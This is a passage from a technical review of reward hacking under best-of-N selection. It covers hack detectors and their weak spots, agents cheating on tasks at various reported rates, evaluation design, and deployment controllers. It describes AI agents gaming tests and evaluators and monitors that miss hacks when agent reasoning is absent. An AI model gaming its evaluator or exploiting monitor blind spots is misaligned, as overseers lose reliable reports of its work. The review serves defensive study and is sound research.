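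| Detector | AUC | False alarms | Accuracy, multi-turn tool use | Accuracy, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The four better detectors do 11 to 16 percentage points worse on datasets of agents that use tools over many turns, the setting where monitoring matters most. Quan and colleagues point out that these datasets also differ from the rest in length, task and labeling, so tool use may not explain the drop.

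Training a detector on known hacks can improve or worsen its detection of new ones. Quan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on five datasets and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each dataset had been the test set. The average AUC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but the changes on individual datasets ranged from a gain of 0.239 to a loss of 0.140. When the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, the AUC was 0.997, so a developer who saw only that figure would overestimate how well the detector handles a new kind of hack.

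Detectors can also depend on the agent describing what it is doing. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small network with 14 million parameters to summarize records of coding agents at work, then fitted a linear probe to the summaries. They compared it with language-model judges that had read similar records:

| Detector | AUC | Hacks caught at 5% false alarms |
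|---|---|---|
| Probe, full record | 0.947 | 83% |
| Same probe, without the agent's written reasoning | 0.621 | 9% |
| Network and probe trained without the reasoning | 0.763 | 23% |
| Language-model judges, with reasoning | 0.947 | 62% |
| Language-model judges, without reasoning | 0.917 | 44% |

The judges' results come from a slightly different set of records, but even without the reasoning, the judges do well enough to show that the agents' actions contain useful evidence. The small network mostly fails to use that evidence.

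The probe's main result may also be inflated. The hacking agents had followed instructions to hack, so a language model rewrote their reasoning to remove explicit references to those instructions. It apparently didn't rewrite the honest records, so the probe could have learned to recognize the rewriter's style. That would also explain part of the drop in the probe's performance when Belenky and colleagues removed the reasoning.

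Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, trained a monitor to detect hacking from the generating model's activations. They trained it on a 20-billion-parameter model that almost never hacked, using examples of hacking and honest work written by another model. They then applied it, unchanged, to a later version that had learned to exploit its tests. In 553 responses, the monitor flagged every hack and raised 14 false alarms, ten of which contained reasoning about an exploit. Using the monitor to steer the activations cut detected hacking from 37.5% to zero and kept every honest answer that had passed the tests, though more responses ended without an answer. The result is impressive for exploits that the developers know about, but the training examples covered the same flaws in the test environment that the later model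 exploited, so the experiment doesn't test the method on unanticipated hacks.

Like the probes used for activation steering, these detectors aren't designed to find honest mistakes that the evaluator overrates, so they can complement a reliability signal but not replace it.

### Base rates

Suppose 2% of outputs are hacks, and a detector catches 80% of them while flagging 5% of honest outputs. Among 10,000 outputs, it catches 160 of the 200 hacks and also flags 490 of the 9,800 honest outputs. Only 160 of its 650 alarms are right, or about one in four. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

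$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of outputs that are hacks, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. To make half of the alarms right at the same prevalence and detection rate, the developer would have to cut false alarms to 1.6%.

Prevalence differs enormously between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, gives Gray Swan's figures for several other models. With the same hypothetical detector, the alarms would be right this often:

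| Model | Cheating rate | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 41% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 58% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 79% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 96% |

A developer shouldn't use these rates in a calculation for a different task. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean cheating in 20% of runs in one scenario and in none of the runs in the others. Rates also depend on who counts and how. Kouremetis cites an earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, that found cheating in 0.3% of logs on a similar cybersecurity benchmark. NIST's figure is a share of all logs and Kouremetis's 37.1% is a share of passes only, but the gap is far too large for that alone to explain it. NIST had people confirm each case it reported and warns that its search may have missed others.

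Selection changes the base rate again. If 2% of candidates are hacks and the evaluator scores them highest, the system selects a hack 73% of the time at N = 64. If the system first discards every flagged candidate, and the detector misses each hack independently 20% of the time, that rate falls to 23%. Discarding 5% of the honest candidates as well hardly matters when there are 64 candidates. The detector is therefore quite useful for screening candidates, even though three of every four alarms are false.

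A controller that searches less after a false alarm loses the benefit of the search it skipped. If one alarm in four is correct, responding is worthwhile when the harm prevented after a correct alarm is more than three times the benefit lost after a false one. A mild response, such as choosing at random from the top quarter of candidates, can meet that condition more easily than discarding the evaluator's scores.

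### A fair test

No published experiment compares the main signals on the same hacks. A fair comparison would need four things.

The candidates should come from a search against the evaluator under test, at the largest N that the system will use. Natural hacks may be too rare to measure, as in the sample where only 19 of 174,760 were hacks. Developers can raise the rate by fine-tuning the generating model on a few examples, as Lyu and colleagues did, or by planting weaknesses in the tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in coding tasks so that a program can automatically detect when an agent uses one. Developers should report results on planted hacks separately, since these may be easier to detect than natural ones.

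Developers should choose the signal's settings on some types of hack and test it on another, preferably one with a different cause. For example, they could tune it on near-empty answers and test it on flattery, because a deployed system also encounters unfamiliar hacks. Randomly splitting examples of the same hack between tuning and testing makes the test much too easy.

Signals should be compared at the same false-alarm rate, such as 1% of good outputs, so that none scores better just by flagging more outputs. This requires a separate threshold for each signal and task. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets one for each judge and environment, because judges' scores fall in different parts of the same 0-to-10 scale. The good outputs should be ones that the same search selected, not random samples, and there should be enough of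 them to measure the rate precisely. With 1,000, a measured rate of 1% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points.

The final test should run the whole controller and compare the true reward of its outputs with that of the best fixed N, a majority vote, and the same controller with its signals shuffled between prompts. This is necessary because a signal can have an excellent AUC and still not improve the answers users receive, for instance if it mostly flags candidates that would have lost anyway. If two controllers' answers are graded right or wrong on 1,000 prompts and the grades differ on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1 percentage point, so the test can detect an improvement of 2 or 3 points but not much less.

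The labels for true reward shouldn't come only from language-model judges, because judges can agree and still be wrong. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, but in a small sample weighted toward difficult cases, their shared verdict matched the human label only 18 times out of 23. Judges do well on some tasks. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a GPT-5 judge had one false positive and missed no known hack on unambiguous programming-contest problems.

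A judge may also give the hack higher scores. After training with the self-praise bonus, the instruction-following model of Wang, Hao and colleagues scored 23.7 on a strict test of instruction following, down from 33.3 without the bonus. But its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, rose from 8.5 to 10.5. Someone who tested the model only on Arena-Hard would have mistaken the hack for an improvement.

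## Running the controller in deployment

A controller that passes these tests still needs a procedure for live requests, a fallback, and regular checks that its settings remain suitable. Once a signal helps choose outputs, the search favors outputs on which the signal is wrong. The controller also has to cope with this problem, which tests on fixed examples can miss.

### One request from start to finish

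Suppose an audit has shown that best-of-64 works well when ensemble disagreement is low and does harm when it is high. The system could then handle each request like this:

1. Draw eight candidates, score them, and measure the disagreement on each.
2. Average the disagreement over all eight.
3. If the average is low, draw 56 more candidates and return the highest-scoring of the 64. If it is moderate, draw no more and pick one of the top four at random. If it is high, ignore the scores and use the fallback.
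4. Log the scores, the disagreement, the branch taken and the output.

If 70% of requests get the full search, the system draws an average of 47 candidates per request instead of 64. With five evaluators, measuring disagreement on only the first eight candidates takes 32 extra evaluations per request, compared with 256 for all 64. Requests that need the second round take longer.

Other signals require different amounts of compute. Yu and colleagues count two extra forward passes per candidate for caution, and these can run in parallel with the scoring. A system that reuses the reward model's features needs only one extra pass. An ensemble of five full models adds four full passes, and 20 rounds of dropout add 19 if the whole model has to run each time.

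*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) tested a loop that samples in batches and can decline to answer. Its reward model learns from comparisons in which the rater may reject every response, so a positive score means a response is good enough, not just better than the others. In one version, the system draws 16 candidates and returns the best if it scores above 0.599. Otherwise it draws 16 more and returns the best of the 32 if it scores above 0.748. If that score is also too low, the system can abstain or pass the request to a person.

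The threshold rises because the best of many bad responses scores higher by luck. Let $F(r)$ be the share of responses to hard prompts that score at most $r$. The threshold $\tau_N$ solves

$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0)$$

so the best of N passes as often as a single response gets a positive score. If that is 5% of the time, each check on its own passes 5% of hard prompts. But the system gets several chances. Two batches of 16 together pass 7.4%, and eight batches of four would pass 13%. The thresholds also come from the reward model's own scores, without true labels, so they can't correct for a type of response that it consistently overrates.

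The test task was small. A model with 270 million parameters wrote movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier determined whether they were positive enough. The loop accepted 63 bad reviews, while best-of-32 with a threshold of zero accepted 210. The loop also accepted fewer reviews overall, 1,116 compared with 1,749, but the share of bad ones still fell from 12% to 5.6%. In 548 of the 884 cases the loop declined, the best candidate was acceptable.

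Stopping early can save computation and improve accuracy. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a process reward model to predict both a solution's chance of success and how certain that prediction is. Their system starts with a few solutions and stops when a cautious estimate of the best one's chance of success exceeds an optimistic estimate for every other. Until then, it draws new continuations from doubtful steps. On four visual reasoning benchmarks, it used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than best-of-16 and was about 1.2 percentage points more accurate on average. Without the stopping rule, it was slightly less accurate than best-of-16. However, this system searches more when its evaluator is uncertain, whereas a controller should search less if the evaluator can't be trusted.

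### Choosing a fallback

When the controller gives up on the scores, something else has to determine the output:

| Fallback | Extra cost | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sample | None, since the system can return a random candidate | The base model is usually good enough |
| Majority vote | Very little | The most common answer is usually right |
| Stronger evaluator | One evaluation per candidate | Its mistakes differ from the first evaluator's |
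| Refusal | No computation, but the user gets no answer | A bad answer does more harm than none |
| Human | Minutes of work and a delay | The person can recognize a good answer |

A majority vote can be far more accurate than a single sample. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared ways of choosing among 32 samples from a small model on 512 GSM8K questions. A single sample was right 20.9% of the time, the majority vote 45.5%, and the choice of a perfect verifier 77.2%. Selecting with a verifier that checked only the answer's format gave 21.3%. A controller that detected that this verifier was useless could therefore more than double accuracy by switching to a vote.

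Voting works badly on the problems where search could help most. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) looked at prompts with both right and wrong answers among 32 samples. When most of the samples were right, the vote was right at least 99% of the time. When right answers were in the minority, the vote was right on only 19% of GSM8K problems, slightly below the 22% for a random choice, and on 39% of problems in Countdown, a number puzzle, compared with 20% for a random choice. A right answer can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong answers are all different.

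The model that wrote the answers is a poor choice for the stronger evaluator. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) found that a solver judged its own derivations to be sound about ten times as often as an independent checker did, so self-checking did more harm than good.

The cost of a stronger evaluator depends on how often the system calls it. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), pairing a cheap judge with a strong one matched the best language-model judge on seven datasets at 5.6% to 46.8% of its cost. Li and colleagues used their localize-then-decide method to build three-tier cascades that called the strongest judge in fewer than 30% of cases. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a cascade that escalated 92% to 100% of items because its first judge was close to chance. Escalation therefore saves the least when the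 first evaluator is least accurate and the controller most needs a stronger one.

A strong evaluator or a human reviewer can check individual claims instead of assessing every candidate in full. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a limited number of checks on claims that could change which candidate is chosen. If half of the answers about a medical scan place a fracture on the left and half on the right, one look at the scan can rule out half of them. In an idealized case, 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims. Checking each claim once identifies the right candidate in six checks, whereas checking whole candidates takes 60 checks to succeed more than 95% of the time.

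Human review is limited by staff time. A service that handles 100,000 requests a day and sends 5% of them to people who need three minutes each requires 250 hours of review every day. Developers should therefore measure how often a fallback would be used before choosing one. In Fadeeva and colleagues' step-by-step method, the fallback after five rejected steps was used for 10% to 26% of steps on MATH, depending on how strict the acceptance rule was. A fallback used that often greatly affects overall quality, so developers should audit it separately.

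### How selection wears out the signal

Suppose a candidate has true quality $q$ and the evaluator overestimates it by $e$, so its score is $q + e$. A reliability signal tries to measure $e$ but makes an error $v$ of its own, so it reads $e + v$. Subtracting $\lambda$ times the signal from the score gives

$$q + e - \lambda(e + v) = q + (1-\lambda)\,e - \lambda v$$

The penalty removes part of the evaluator's error but adds part of the signal's error. Best-of-N now favors candidates with a negative $v$, for which the signal is too low.

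Let $q$, $e$ and $v$ be independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best weight is then $\lambda = 0.5$. These are the averages for the winning candidate:

| N | Selection by | True quality | Evaluator's overestimate | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Score alone | 1.66 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 64 | Score and penalty | 1.91 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 512 | Score alone | 2.15 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
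| 512 | Score and penalty | 2.49 | 1.24 | 0 |

The penalty is worth using because it raises true quality at both values of N. But at N = 64 the evaluator still overrates the winner by 0.96, while the winner's signal averages zero, the same as a random candidate's. This happens because the penalized score, at the best weight, already accounts for all the signal's information about the error, which leaves the score and the signal uncorrelated. Going from N = 64 to N = 512 increases the overestimate, but the signal still averages zero. An operator who tracked the average signal on returned outputs would conclude that the evaluator was fine at any N.

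More search still helps in this example because all the errors are normal, but it can do harm if the signal misses an entire type of overrated output.

There are two ways to keep a useful warning. One is to reserve a second signal for monitoring. In the example, a second signal with independent errors would average 0.96 on the winners at N = 64, correctly showing the remaining overestimate. This works only while the signal plays no part in selection, which rules out discarding flagged outputs and trying again. The other way is to average the signal over the first eight candidates, as in the procedure above. That average doesn't depend on which candidate wins, so the search can't lower it.

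Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, measured a similar effect with simulated robots. A model proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions, and a verifier simulated each one to predict its progress and any safety violations. The researchers added errors to the verifier's simulation, such as noise in the positions of objects. They then discarded every sequence with a predicted violation and picked the remaining one with the most predicted progress. This method chose an unsafe sequence in 95 decisions with 5 proposals and in 161 with 75. Part of the increase may come from situations in which none of the first five sequences passed the safety check, because those don't count as decisions with 5 proposals.

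Khattar and colleagues conclude that no rule based on the verifier's own predictions can filter out these actions. That is true, but weaker selection can still make the robot less likely to choose them. Search still reduced violations overall, from 10.3% of episodes without search to 9.1% at N = 75, across 60 tasks and three kinds of verifier error. With an accurate verifier, violations fell to 4.5%, so the errors removed about four-fifths of the safety benefit.

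### Best-of-N behind a safety filter

Many systems discard candidates that a safety model rejects, then return the remaining one with the highest reward. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) use the term *safety hacking* for cases where the returned output passes the filter but is unsafe. Their analysis also applies to a controller that discards candidates when a reliability signal crosses a threshold.

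In their toy problem, 39% of outputs are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The safe outputs have a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors have five times the spread on the unsafe outputs that pass. At N = 1, about 2.3% of returned outputs were unsafe. At N = 8,192, 99.96% were unsafe, and the average true reward had fallen from 0.79 to 0.20. When the errors had the same spread on safe and unsafe outputs that pass, the unsafe share dropped to zero by N = 32. A large search is therefore dangerous only if the reward model scores some unsafe outputs that pass the filter higher than it scores safe outputs.

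The language-model experiment used 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests, with 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses, and a separate classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark decided which ones were really unsafe. Wachi and colleagues compared two reward models on the same filtered responses:

| Reward model | Unsafe at N = 1 | Unsafe at N = 256 | No safe response passed | An unsafe response outscored the safe ones |
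|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver 7B | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork 8B | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The last two columns break down the unsafe results at N = 256. Changing the reward model turned a harmful search into a helpful one, even though the filter made the same mistakes. Developers should therefore test a filter or reliability signal together with the reward model at the N they plan to use, not only on its own.

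These percentages cover only requests that got an answer, so they understate the effect. With another filter, ShieldGemma, the unsafe share of answers rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, while the share of requests that got no answer because nothing passed the filter fell from 14.2% to 1.3%. Unsafe answers therefore rose from roughly 10% to 15% of all requests.

Wachi and colleagues also tried a gentler rule, which applies the linear weights of InferenceTimePessimism to the candidates that pass the filter. If a fraction $\kappa$ of those candidates is unsafe, the chance of returning an unsafe one is at most

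$$\kappa + \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

where $C$ is the average squared weight. This limit doesn't grow with N, but it is loose. In the toy problem, $\kappa$ is 2.5% and $C$ can be as high as 5, so the formula allows 34%, while the measured rate never exceeded 2.4%. With the Skywork reward model, the gentler rule returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time at N = 256, more than the 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N, so pessimism again has a cost when the reward model is good.

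### Keeping the settings current

Researchers tested these methods on fixed data. Rho and Lee used movie reviews, Wachi and colleagues benchmark prompts, Yu and colleagues reasoning benchmarks, and Khattar and colleagues a simulator. In those tests, the models stayed the same and no user tried to influence the controller. In a live service, both can change, and an old audit may no longer apply:

| Change | What the developer can keep | What needs redoing |
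|---|---|---|
| New evaluator or scoring template | True labels of the audited candidates | Scores, signals and thresholds |
| New generating model | The prompts and the labeling process | Candidates, labels, reference set and thresholds |
| New kinds of request | Results for the old kinds | Candidates and labels for the new prompts |

If an audit labeled every candidate, the same labels can be used to test a new evaluator with almost no extra work. Labels for only the selected candidates are less useful, because a new evaluator selects different ones and a conformal threshold based on the old selections no longer applies.

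In the new audit, developers should compare the judge's choice with the best candidate for the same prompt, using fresh samples from the deployed model. Counting the pairs a judge ranks correctly can be misleading. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four candidates whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that swaps only the top two gets five of the six pairs right but picks a candidate 0.20 worse than the best, while one that reverses only the bottom three gets half of the pairs right and still picks the best.

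Between full audits, developers can label a random sample of live outputs. Labeling only flagged outputs would miss the errors that the signal misses. For a small random share of requests, the system should run the full search alongside the controller's choice, so that graders can compare the two outputs without knowing which is which. Without this comparison, developers can't tell whether reducing the search helped. If the grades differ on 10% of the pairs, 300 pairs are enough to detect a loss of 5 percentage points but not 2. User ratings are a poor substitute for careful labels, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed.

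The share of requests on which the controller reduces search is easier to monitor because it needs no labels. If that share is normally 8% of 10,000 daily requests, chance alone moves it by about 0.3 percentage points from day to day. A jump to 10% would stand out immediately and could come from new kinds of request or a change in the scale of the scores. A steady rate is less informative, since the evaluator may have developed errors that the signal doesn't detect.

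Complete logs also let someone check that the system followed its own rules, which matters to a customer who pays per sample. According to *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026), such a check for adaptive best-of-N would have to test whether the whole sequence of rewards is plausible, including where it crosses the stopping threshold. The paper leaves this test to future work.

Users can also learn how the controller behaves. If the fallback is a human or a more expensive model, some will discover that odd formatting raises the distance signal and gets them better service. An attacker could do the same to overload the reviewers. If the fallback is a refusal, users will reword their requests until one gets through. When each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a bad answer that passes the checks, ten attempts have an 18% chance of producing at least one. These retries are a form of search. The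 controller doesn't count them unless the developer makes it treat similar requests from one user as a single request with a shared budget.

A user's wording can also make an exploit easier to find. If it raises the exploit's frequency from 1 in 10,000 outputs to 1 in 100, the chance that 64 candidates include it rises from 0.6% to 47%. Developers who audited only ordinary prompts would have approved N = 64, so they should also include prompts from people who are trying to fool the evaluator.
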